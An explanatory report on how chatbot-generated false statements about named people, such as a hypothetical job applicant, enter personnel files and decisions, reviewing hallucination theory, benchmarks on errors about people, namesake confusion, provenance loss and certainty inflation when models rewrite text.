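# When chatbot statements about people become records used in decisions

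## How a generated sentence becomes a record

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting the likely next word. *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026), a law-review article on how AI errors spread through the professions, lists legal briefs, patient summaries and market reports among the documents that people now draft with these models. Many such documents contain statements about particular people. Some of those statements are false and can end up in a file that somebody later consults before deciding on a job, a loan or an insurance policy.

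A *generated claim* is a statement, true or false, that a language model wrote about an identifiable person. A *record* is a stored statement that later readers treat as established and use without asking how it was produced. A generated claim usually becomes a record in a *decision pipeline*, the chain of people and software that information about a person passes through before someone makes a decision about them.

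### One applicant, four steps

In a hypothetical case, Carol Whitlock applies for a job as payroll manager at a hospital. A recruiter gives a chatbot her CV and a letter from her last employer, lets it search the web, and asks for a short profile. The chatbot writes five sentences, four of them accurate. Although nobody ever investigated Whitlock, the fifth reads, "Whitlock left her last employer after an investigation into payroll irregularities."

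The recruiter then pastes the generated profile into the notes field of the hospital's applicant system, which stores the text, the date and the recruiter's login. The prompt, the search results and the small-print warning that chatbots can make mistakes remain in the chat window.

A colleague then writes a shortlist memo and shortens the sentence to "left after payroll investigation". The applicant system's own AI feature condenses the notes and the memo into a briefing for the interview panel, so a claim that one model generated once now appears in three documents.

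Finally, the hiring manager, who has met neither the recruiter nor Whitlock, reads the file the evening before the panel meets, sees the investigation mentioned in three places, and takes Whitlock off the list. Nobody in the chain acted in bad faith, and each could assume that somebody earlier had checked.

Haber describes the same process across whole professions, in which an error enters through one person's use of a tool, gains legitimacy from procedures that institutions built for human authors, and spreads through shared databases. The article's best evidence comes from the courts, where a public list had reached 979 cases of AI-fabricated material by March 2026. But such errors are easier to catch in court filings, because an opposing lawyer has every reason to look up a citation, and there is no opposing lawyer to check Whitlock's file.

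### Three ways the sentence can be wrong

The sentence about the investigation could have come about in quite different ways:

- **Invention:** no such investigation took place anywhere, and the model simply composed a plausible sentence.
- **Mistaken identity:** a different Carol Whitlock, a payroll clerk in another city, did face an investigation.
- **Distortion:** the employer's letter mentions that she "left during a routine payroll audit", and the model turned the audit into an investigation.

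All three errors are hard to catch by checking. A search for an invented event finds nothing, but a hurried reader may assume the search was poor. In a case of mistaken identity, the search finds a genuine, damning document about someone else, which seems to confirm the false claim. A distortion can be caught only by comparing the sentence's wording with the letter's.

There are real cases of each. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) recounts how invented quotations from real people were published under a European journalist's name. Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled* uses "mistaken identity" to describe a Google search summary that, according to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, called him a sex offender. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports a harmless but crude error that merged two women called Eleonora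 Gonzaga, one of whom died in 1550 while the other married an emperor in 1622. Software can guard against such confusion. *mimeo* (2026), a tool that compiles a public figure's work for use by AI systems, first uses a web search and a model call to decide whether the name is ambiguous, and in unattended runs it stops if it is. Its developers had in mind an economist and a basketball coach with the same name, who are easier to tell apart than two payroll clerks would be.

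Distortion often takes the form of *certainty inflation*, in which a rewrite states a claim more firmly than its source did. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) sets out to measure cases where the source text reads that evidence suggests X "may cause" Y, and the rewrite reads that X causes Y. Records can also be wrong in other ways. *FACTWASH* (2026) examined faulty entries that AI systems had written into their stored memory from business email. Of 29 faulty entries, 27 were wrong, invented or inferred, and only two had dropped a qualification such as "may". The share with dropped qualifications was far higher, 11 of 20, in conversations that researchers had deliberately seeded with hearsay. One entry from the business email recorded Lynn as working with Steve in logistics, but the source was only a message to the two of them with a question about whether logistics could build a report. A genuine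 source document therefore gives a checker somewhere to look, but its existence is only weak evidence that the claim is right.

### Where a model gets its statements about a person

A model can generate statements about a person from what it learned in training, which works well for people described on thousands of pages. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a theoretical paper, uses birthdays to explain where this fails. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, and models seldom get it wrong, but another person's may appear only once, in an obituary. Any birthday has 364 wrong answers, and no general pattern in language points to the right one. The paper's mathematical bound on such errors rests on the *singleton rate*, which reflects how many of these facts appear exactly once in the training text. Most facts about Carol Whitlock, if they appear there at all, would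 appear only once.

A model with little information about a person may guess instead of declining to answer. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some obscure and some made up. Models often declined to answer when the item did not exist, but they guessed more about obscure real ones, perhaps because a slight mention in the training text is enough to prompt a guess. The questions were not about people, but an applicant with an old staff page and one mention in a local newspaper is more like an obscure artwork than a made-up one.

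The other route is through documents. A user attaches them, or software searches for them and passes the text to the model with the question, which is known as *retrieval-augmented generation*. This cuts errors considerably. On FActScore, which tests model-written biographies, OpenAI measured an error rate for its model gpt-5-thinking of 3.7 per cent without web browsing and 1.0 per cent with it. On HalluHard's main test, a set of deliberately difficult questions on law, medicine, research and coding, web search lowered the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded, from 60.0 to 30.2 per cent.

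The errors that remain when a model can search have several causes. *SoK* (2026), a review of systems in which a model directs its own searches, lists passages that are on topic but do not contain the answer, documents that contradict each other, and text that the model overlooks in the middle of a long input. A false claim from an early search can also shape the next search. Fan and colleagues found that search repaired references much better than it repaired content. In their research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent, while the share whose content the cited source did not support fell from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. A working link beside a sentence therefore gives a recruiter only weak assurance that the source supports it. Searching by name can also lead to mistaken identity, since the results may cover everyone who has that name.

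A model given a document can still answer from its training. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses the term *parametric leakage* for an answer that a model produces from training when it should have relied on the retrieved text. Wang and Song (2026) tested for this in *When the Text Is Silent*. They wrote short notes about ordinary people, such as someone who had just joined a community choir, and gave these people the names of 995 public figures. Three models then had to label each person's occupation, age and country from the note alone, with "cannot determine" as an allowed answer. When a note contradicted what the models had learned about the public figure, all three followed the note. When a note gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the public figure's occupation in 17.0 per cent of cases, but never did so for made-up names. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in the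 missing occupation.

Of Luna's unsupported labels, 98.6 per cent were true of the celebrity, so a fact-checker using an encyclopedia would pass them. In a further test with thin applicant profiles, a famous name raised Gemini's rating of leadership suitability by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. Luna's rating rose by 0.22 points, but this result did not clearly hold up when Wang and Song repeated the analysis on names they had set aside. Sharing only a surname with someone famous had no reliable effect. The danger therefore arises when a file contains little information about a person. The experiment provides no evidence about people who share a name with someone obscure.

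### What separates a record from a chat answer

A *hallucination* is a statement by a model that neither its sources nor the facts support. Someone who reads one in a chat window asked the question, knows that a machine answered, and can ask again. Someone who later reads the same statement in a file has none of these advantages.

The hospital may keep Whitlock's file for years and open it again when she applies for another post. People who read the file do not see the prompt that produced the chatbot's statement. "Summarise this applicant" and "Is there anything worrying about this applicant?" invite different answers, and the hiring manager cannot tell which one the recruiter typed.

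Readers also trust what a file contains because they trust whoever keeps it. They believe a personnel note because a personnel department holds it, much as Haber describes fabricated references gaining standing from peer review and court procedure. The person described could spot an error immediately but is often the last to hear of it. Whitlock may never see her file. She receives a polite refusal and, unless the law obliges the hospital to tell her more, has no occasion to object. CKOM reports that MacIsaac learned of the summary about him only because a concert host confronted him with it.

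### Lost origins, borrowed trust

*Provenance* is the information that shows where a claim came from, who or what changed it, and whether anyone checked it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, distinguishes what influenced an output from what supports it. A false item in a system's memory can cause an action without supporting it. If the sentence about Whitlock came from a web page about someone else with her name, the page influenced the sentence but doesn't support it, so a log listing the page as a source would be accurate but misleading.

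*Provenance loss* is the loss of this information when a person or system copies, summarises or passes on a claim. Statements from training have little of it to lose. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) explains that current models keep no record linking the text they generate to the documents behind it, and that users who ask for references frequently get invented ones. For statements from retrieved documents, the main loss occurs when the recruiter pastes the sentence without the links. More is lost when the claim is repeated. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models web pages that all traced back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post. When asked directly, the older model GPT-4o judged the origin correctly in 97 of 100 cases. When the next step in the chain received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers presented the claim as established. The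 scenarios were fictional and several newer models did far better on the basic task, so the figures show how provenance can be lost but don't measure how often this happens in offices today.

*Error laundering* is the process by which a false or unverified claim gains credibility by passing through a source or procedure that readers trust. The term is not settled, and researchers use "laundering" in narrower senses. Jiao and colleagues use it for cases where readers mistake many mentions of one weak source for independent confirmation. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) defines "confidence laundering" as the trust that weak analysis gains from a professional format. Whitlock's file involves both, and the personnel department's standing also lends the claim credibility. Error laundering can happen even when the claim is true. If Whitlock had in fact left after an investigation,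 the hiring manager would still have relied on a sentence that nobody had verified.

Laundering starts when the recruiter pastes the profile into an official system, and each repetition adds to it. The three mentions in the file are a case of *source dependence*, in which seemingly separate sources all rest on one origin. Careful wording offers limited protection. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) describes how articles that attribute a false detail to others, or print it beside a correction, still add to the number of places where readers meet it. Software can also treat repeated reports as independent confirmation, before the manager makes the same mistake. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two of the AI models judging false claims about invented people accepted far more of them when the number of reports rose from one to three, and a note that the copies shared one source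 made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take account of such notes, so the AI feature that writes the panel's briefing could behave either way.

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. Haber uses the term more loosely, for overestimating how reliable machines are, and cites a 1997 study of airline pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. The study distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they miss something the machine failed to flag. Pilots who felt accountable for their decisions made fewer of both. In Whitlock's case the bias acts chiefly at the copying step, when the recruiter has the employer's letter open on the same screen and pastes the sentence anyway. It may play no part in the later decision, because the hiring manager is trusting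 a colleague's file and does not know that a machine wrote the sentence. A warning about chatbots would therefore have to reach the recruiter before the sentence is copied.

It is uncertain how strongly fluent prose contributes to this bias. Haber writes that confident, polished output makes critical evaluation "nearly impossible". Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, thinks that fluency and an authoritative tone could make false output seem credible, but calls the effect speculative and asks for tests.

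### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can explain why some facts about people are riskier than others, and benchmarks count errors on a fixed set of questions, but neither counts the errors in personnel files. Experiments on models can identify causes because they change one thing at a time, such as the number of copies of a text or whether the text omits a fact. However, they usually use invented people and often use models that companies have since replaced. Experiments on human reviewers can also identify causes, but the reviewers know that they are in a study and that nobody's job depends on their answers.

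An investigated case can prove that the whole chain, from generated sentence to refusal, has happened to someone, but not how often it happens, because cases come to light only after somebody notices the error. Haber concedes that this makes undetected errors hard to demonstrate at all. Evidence from hiring, background checks and underwriting shows where generated text enters decisions, but seldom which sentence determined the outcome. A court ruling establishes what the keeper of a file owed to a person under one country's law, while a complaint that no court has yet decided contains only one side's account. Tests of safeguards measure how well a label or a check works under test conditions, but a recruiter who is short of time may ignore the label or skip the check.

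## How often models say false things about named people

A language model learns in two stages. *Pretraining* on a huge body of text produces a *base model*, which continues a passage as its training text would. *Post-training* then turns the base model into a chatbot that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining leads models to make false statements, and that the problem persists because developers test finished models in ways that reward guessing.

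### Why a base model gets people wrong

Kalai and his co-authors argue that writing a true sentence is at least as hard as recognising one. They consider a set of statements, half of them true and half plausible but false, and use the base model to sort them, counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the share of errors in what the model writes is at least roughly twice the share of statements it sorts wrongly. Both shares can be close to zero where a pattern separates true from false, as in spelling. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so a model whose training data lacks the date can only guess.

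How often models say false things about named people depends on how many of the people in users' questions are missing from the training text. Alan Turing found that the number of items appearing exactly once in a sample can be used to estimate how much the sample leaves out. If a birdwatcher logs 1,000 birds, and 200 are the only ones of their species in the log, then about a fifth of later sightings will be of new species. The same reasoning applies to facts in a training text, where the share that appear only once is called the singleton rate. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, many more are probably missing, and a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

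For facts that follow no pattern, this bound holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays *E* is 364, so the second term subtracts about half a percentage point. With 100 million training examples, the third subtracts about 1.5 points. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent, a well-calibrated base model would therefore be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get close to an error rate of *s*, so the bound could not be much higher.

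This error rate is an average, and most of the errors are about people with little written about them. But such errors can affect even a well-published computer scientist like Kalai, who has a much larger written record than an applicant like Whitlock. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Kalai's birthday three times and gave a different wrong date each time, although it was told to answer only if it knew the date. Three popular chatbots, answering without web search, each gave the wrong title and year for Kalai's dissertation.

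The bound is useless for yes-or-no questions. "Was Whitlock ever investigated?" has only one wrong answer, so *E* is 1, the second term is 2, and the bound falls below zero. A separate theorem covers questions with few possible answers, but it relates errors to how well a type of model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, not to the singleton rate. The birthday result matters more when a recruiter asks for a profile, because employers, dates, job titles and reasons for leaving have many plausible wrong values. That result is also a best case, because its proof assumes that the training text contains no errors.

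The bound also doesn't predict how often a finished chatbot will be wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, with a large *δ*. Kalai and his co-authors therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. Hallucination follows from pretraining, but post-training can bring a model's error rate below the bound by teaching it to decline to answer.

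### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and his co-authors checked ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

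Suppose that a model is asked for the birthdays of 1,000 obscure people and has learned 300 of them (the numbers are invented). If it declines to answer the other 700 questions, it scores 300 and states nothing false. If it guesses, about two of the guesses will be right by luck. Its score rises to about 302, which puts it ahead on a leaderboard, but it has also stated about 698 false birthdays.

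The proposed remedy is to write a *confidence target* into the test question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 per cent confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points, a right one earns one, and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 60 per cent confident would then lose three points on average by answering (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9), whereas under ordinary grading it would gain 0.6. In general, a target of *t* requires a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), so that answering raises the average score only when confidence is above *t*. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does in practice, but the paper calls this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the use and the users.

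It is harder to notice when a model declines to answer in a profile than in a quiz. If the model has no reliable information about why Whitlock left her last job, it should leave that sentence out, and the recruiter would get four sentences instead of five without noticing a gap. A developer who rewards thorough profiles therefore also rewards guessing at the fifth sentence. Web search doesn't remove this incentive, because ordinary grading still favours a guess when the search doesn't settle the question, as will often happen with people who have little written about them.

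### PersonQA and the tests that replaced it

OpenAI's PersonQA test measures errors about people directly, using questions about publicly available facts on them. OpenAI reports the share of right answers and the share of wrong ones, which it calls the hallucination rate. In April 2025 it published results for its models o3 and o4-mini, and Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* pointed out how much worse they were than the older o1's. Three months later OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report accompanying that product, gave figures for models with web access and explained that the earlier o3 results came from a version without it.

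| Model, 2025 | Web browsing | Wrong answers on PersonQA |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | no | 16% |
| o3 | no | 33% |
| o4-mini | no | 48% |
| o3 | yes | 2.4% |
| ChatGPT agent | yes | 4.3% |

The rate was higher for o3 than for o1, so a newer model can do worse on this measure, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell whether o3 had stored fewer facts or had declined to answer less often. Browsing cut o3's rate from 33 to 2.4 per cent, which shows how much it helps when a question asks for a single fact that is on the web. With browsing, o3 answered 96.6 per cent of the questions correctly and presumably declined the remaining 1 per cent.

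The same model did much worse outside the test. When OpenAI checked factual claims in real ChatGPT conversations with browsing switched on, 12.7 per cent of o3's claims were wrong, and 22 per cent of its responses contained at least one major error. For the newer gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5 and 4.8 per cent. The conversations covered all topics, so these are not error rates for claims about people. But they suggest that PersonQA with browsing underestimates how often a model makes errors in ordinary use, because users ask for longer answers and a search can't always answer their questions.

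Both sets of results are now out of date, and OpenAI's 2026 reports contain no directly comparable ones. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and doesn't include PersonQA. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 per cent more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses contained an error only 3 per cent less often, because it made more claims per response. The smaller improvement matters more to a recruiter who pastes a whole profile, since one false sentence is enough to cause harm.

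OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses the same kind of flagged conversation. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to errors, so error rates should be much higher than in everyday use. The cards show that models are improving, but their hallucination sections give no current error rate for statements about people.

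### What models store about better- and lesser-known people

PersonQA's scores don't show whether models make more errors about people who have less written about them. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) approached this by measuring what models had stored about 200 people with entries in Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia. Half had a high web presence and half a low one, judged by the views, length and number of language editions of their Wikipedia articles. Staufer tested 15 models with WikiMem, a set of sentence templates for facts about people.

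The test covered each person's occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Staufer took a sentence containing the true value, swapped in 100 false values, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each version. The comparison was corrected for how probable the model would make each value for any person and for someone with a similar-looking name, so that the model would not score well on French citizenship just because a name sounded French. If the true value still ranked first, the model had probably stored the fact.

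In Meta's LLaMA 3.1-8B, a fairly small model, the average rate was 38.8 per cent for the well-known people and 22.4 per cent for the lesser-known. The rate was higher for the well-known people in all the models, as the theory predicts. These rates come from a strict count, which requires the true value to come first consistently across eleven phrasings. When one successful phrasing was enough, LLaMA's rate for the well-known people rose above 80 per cent for every type of fact. Whether a model produces a fact it has stored may therefore depend on how the recruiter words the question.

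Staufer concludes that larger models don't necessarily memorise more facts but are more certain of the ones they do memorise. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA had a rate of 18.7 per cent for the lesser-known people, lower than that of the 8-billion-parameter version. But when a model had stored a fact, the true value's lead over its rivals tended to grow with the model's size. The choice of training text probably matters too. One mid-sized model from the French company Mistral had stored no facts for 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, and Staufer suspects that its developers had filtered or deduplicated the text.

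WikiMem measures whether models have stored true facts about people. A low rate suggests a risk of false statements but doesn't show how often they occur, because a model that has stored nothing about someone may decline to answer. The models tested were openly available and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's largest systems.

### Audits of people who are not famous

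Even Staufer's lesser-known people have Wikidata entries, which most job applicants lack. Few researchers test models on more obscure people, partly because checking a model's answers about a private person requires collecting the true details, which raises privacy problems. Wang and Song, who put public figures' names on notes about ordinary people, state that they collected no personal data from private individuals, and they screened their made-up names to exclude anyone notable.

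In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a computer scientist at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, tested models on his own life. He sent the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, using the developers' programming interfaces rather than their chat websites, and marked the answers himself. Thirteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, made no errors. GPT-5.1 made two, Gemini 3 Pro made four, Grok 4 made nine, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

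Most of the errors would not stand out in an applicant's file. Several models dated his doctorate to 2007 or 2009 instead of 2008, named the wrong university, or listed a postdoctoral post he never held. Other errors were flattering, such as a European Research Council grant he never received. A recruiter who later compared such a model-generated profile with his real CV might wrongly conclude that he had exaggerated his career.

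Newer models were not always more accurate. Gemini 2.0 Flash made no errors, and the later Gemini 3 Pro made four. Some models may have done well partly by writing less. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest biography and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b wrote the longest, at about eight times the length. Qwen3-235B replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name, which would have been one of the safer answers for a hiring manager. Monperrus accepts the reply as correct but counts it as a different kind of failure because it gave no biography.

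Monperrus also asked other models to find the errors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. It used a list of known errors that Monperrus had compiled from his own knowledge, but an employer has no such list for an applicant.

Monperrus regards himself as representative of average individuals because he is not widely known. But an academic leaves behind staff pages, papers and software projects that a payroll manager does not, which makes him an easier subject for the models. The results also cover only one person, with one biography from each model, so a difference of two or three errors between models may mean little. Unlike Whitlock, Monperrus has no known namesakes, which he counts as an advantage because every fact a model retrieves must be about him.

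There is little evidence on how often models confuse people who share a name. Magnussen and Böhme (2026), in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, list this confusion as a separate cause of false statements. They checked several widely cited surveys of privacy research on language models and found no discussion of whether personal data was accurate, because the field concentrates on leaks. They also searched incident databases and complaints and found very few documented cases of false personal data of any kind, possibly because people rarely discover and report such errors. WikiMem doesn't measure how often models confuse namesakes, because its correction for similar names uses scrambled spellings, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe", rather than other real people called Jane Doe.

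Searching the web can introduce a related error even when the name is unique. Magnussen and Böhme describe how in August 2024 Microsoft's Bing Copilot confused Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, with the accused in cases he had covered, and presented him as the perpetrator. A test that asks for a birthplace or an occupation would not catch this error, which would be far more damaging than a wrong birthplace.

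Error rates may be higher for ordinary people than for public figures, but they need not be, because a model may also decline to answer more often when it has nothing stored about a name, as Qwen3-235B did. Fan and colleagues found that models guessed more about obscure real artworks and papers than about made-up ones, which suggests that the risk is greatest for people who are neither well known nor entirely unknown to the model. Benchmarks on public figures can't settle this, so PersonQA's 2.4 per cent can't be assumed to hold for job applicants.

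### From error rates to false flags

PersonQA, WikiMem and MonperrusBench also do not measure how often a model invents a damaging fact about a person when none exists. An employer who screens applicants needs to know this, because the employer wants to find out whether such a fact exists, and for most applicants it does not. PersonQA's questions are about facts that do exist, such as where someone was born.

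A model that rarely invents facts about people can still produce many false flags. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model screens 10,000 applicants, of whom 100 have a disqualifying fact in their past. The model correctly flags 90 of them, but it also invents a disqualifying fact for 0.5 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 50 people. About 36 per cent of the 140 flags the employer receives are therefore false. Yet the model has classified 9,940 of the 10,000 applicants correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 99.4 per cent.

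Now suppose that reviewers catch half of the false flags and keep all the true ones. About 25 of the remaining 115 flags, or 22 per cent, are still false. Real reviewers may do better or worse, and they will probably find some errors harder to catch than others. They also don't see the ten applicants whose disqualifying facts the model missed.

The share of false flags depends heavily on how common the disqualifying fact is. If *p* is the share of applicants who have it, *d* the share of those whom the model reports, and *f* the share of the others for whom it invents one, then:

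share of flags that are false = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*)

The table keeps *d* at 90 per cent and changes the other two, again with invented numbers.

| Applicants with the fact, out of 10,000 | Rate of invention | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 90 | 50 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
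| 100 | 0.05% | 90 | 5 | 5% |

The same model could therefore be useful for spotting something common, such as a gap in employment, and mostly wrong about something rare, such as an investigation for fraud. The rare facts tend to be the most damaging. Cutting the rate of invention tenfold would reduce the share of flags that are false from 36 to 5 per cent, so the lower error rates of newer models matter a great deal. But an employer can't work out the share for its own applicants without estimates of both *p* and *f*.

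A 0.5 per cent error rate gives an applicant with a clean record a 1 in 200 risk of a false flag each time an employer runs the model. If errors occurred at random, someone who applied to 20 employers would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one false flag. If all 20 used the same model and it repeated the same error about the same name, 1 applicant in 200 would be falsely flagged by every employer and the rest by none.

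## Experiments on what models lose when they rewrite and pass on claims

Error rates measure how often a model is wrong when it first writes a sentence about someone. In Whitlock's file, a colleague then shortened the sentence and an AI feature condensed it again. Each version could sound firmer than the one before, or say less about where the claim came from. Researchers can reproduce such a chain by asking a model to rewrite a text and passing the result on. Unlike the hiring manager, they have the original and can compare every later version with it.

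### The "broken telephone" studies

The first experiments were modelled on the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had models pass texts along a chain and tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. These properties drifted towards typical values, and the tendency was stronger for toxicity than for length. The study did not measure whether the facts in the texts were preserved.

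*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured what small open models lose when they translate short documents out of English and back 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After fifty, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after a hundred, the compensation went to a small car. The offender had become the victim, but the number 50,000 remained throughout, so a reader who checked only that most memorable detail would have found it in the original.

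The models lost facts slowly in chains of translation through French and much faster through Thai. Chains that mixed several languages and models kept only 5 to 8 per cent of the original facts after ten rounds. The models also lost facts when they only rephrased English text. Personnel files don't go through a hundred rounds of translation, and these models were far weaker than the ones offices use now, so these rates are weak evidence about hiring.

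Mohamed and colleagues also found two ways to slow the loss. One was a stricter prompt telling the model not to add, omit or change any detail. The other was a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy dipped slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady.

### Measuring how firmly a sentence states a claim

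A rewrite can make a text sound more certain, for example by dropping a "may", without changing any of its facts. For *From 'May' to 'Is'*, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, could not measure this certainty inflation by comparing the certainty scores of texts, because existing classifiers gave nearly all texts high scores. One classifier gave 0.997 out of 1 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

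The researchers therefore had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. It chose one of five answers, from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They asked twice, with the order swapped, and counted the pair as a tie if the model picked different texts. *Certainty distortion* is the share of rewrites that are either more or less certain than their source.

An early version of this judge caught 99 of 100 sentences that the researchers had deliberately weakened and 91 of 100 that they had strengthened. It also reported a difference in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain, so some of the measured distortion may be noise.

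The researchers then compared the judge with 129 people, who each rated 20 pairs from a set of 240. The raters agreed only weakly, at about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a rewrite that sounds firmer to one hiring manager may sound the same to another. The judge predicted the average human rating better than a typical individual rater did, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34.

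### Changes after a single rewrite

The main tests used 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge. Five models paraphrased the scientific findings or rewrote them for the *New York Times*, and paraphrased the X-ray sentences or simplified them for patients. The table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed.

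| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

The highest figures, about 75 per cent, come from the news task, where the models were prompted to write like journalists. Journalistic style probably doesn't fully explain them, because the same judge found a change in only 23.9 per cent of the news versions written by people. Those writers, however, had other aims and more context.

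Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama did both about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences. The models were most likely to raise certainty in tentative sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50 to 75 per cent of the least certain scientific findings. One X-ray report noted that the outline of the heart "appears" normal in size, and the paraphrase read, "The heart is a normal size."

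A recruiter is more likely to ask for a summary of a whole letter than for a paraphrase of one sentence. When the models rewrote or summarised 500 academic abstracts, the certainty of 15 to 25 per cent of the claims changed, well below the rates for single sentences. But increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, a greater imbalance than for single sentences. In full X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2 to 5 per cent of sentences. The researchers have not yet checked this document-level measure against human readers.

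### Five rewrites in a row

The researchers also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For the scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first rewrite. For the X-ray sentences, the share that sounded firmer than the original kept growing, rising for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 20 per cent after one rewrite to 40 per cent after five. It would have reached 67 per cent if each rewrite had strengthened 20 per cent of the remaining sentences, so some sentences were evidently less likely to be strengthened than others. The share that sounded weaker stayed roughly flat.

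X-ray reports contain about three times as many hedges per hundred words as the scientific findings. This may explain the difference, because more hedges can be lost at each step. Nobody has yet run the experiment on personnel notes, but they are probably more like X-ray reports than like scientific findings, because personnel notes and X-ray reports both record observations about one person who is unlikely to appear in the training text. If so, rewriting a personnel note once would carry a fairly low risk, but the risk would grow over repeated rewrites.

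### Larger models and stricter instructions

Larger models did better in some families. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7 per cent of findings, against 74.8 per cent for the smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1 per cent, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. But it raised the certainty of only 15.1 per cent of findings, so about two thirds of its changes weakened the claim. The judge model belongs to the same family as GPT-5.4, which could have biased the result, but an older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order. The study covered no flagship model released since the spring of 2026.

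Weakening a claim can also harm the person it describes. If a summary adds "reportedly" to a letter's statement that an inquiry cleared Whitlock, a cautious manager may hesitate.

Setting the temperature to zero, which removes chance from the choice of words, increased certainty distortion by 9 to 20 per cent, mostly because more claims became firmer. Mohamed and colleagues had found that a low temperature preserves facts, so an office that chooses one for accuracy could also lose hedges.

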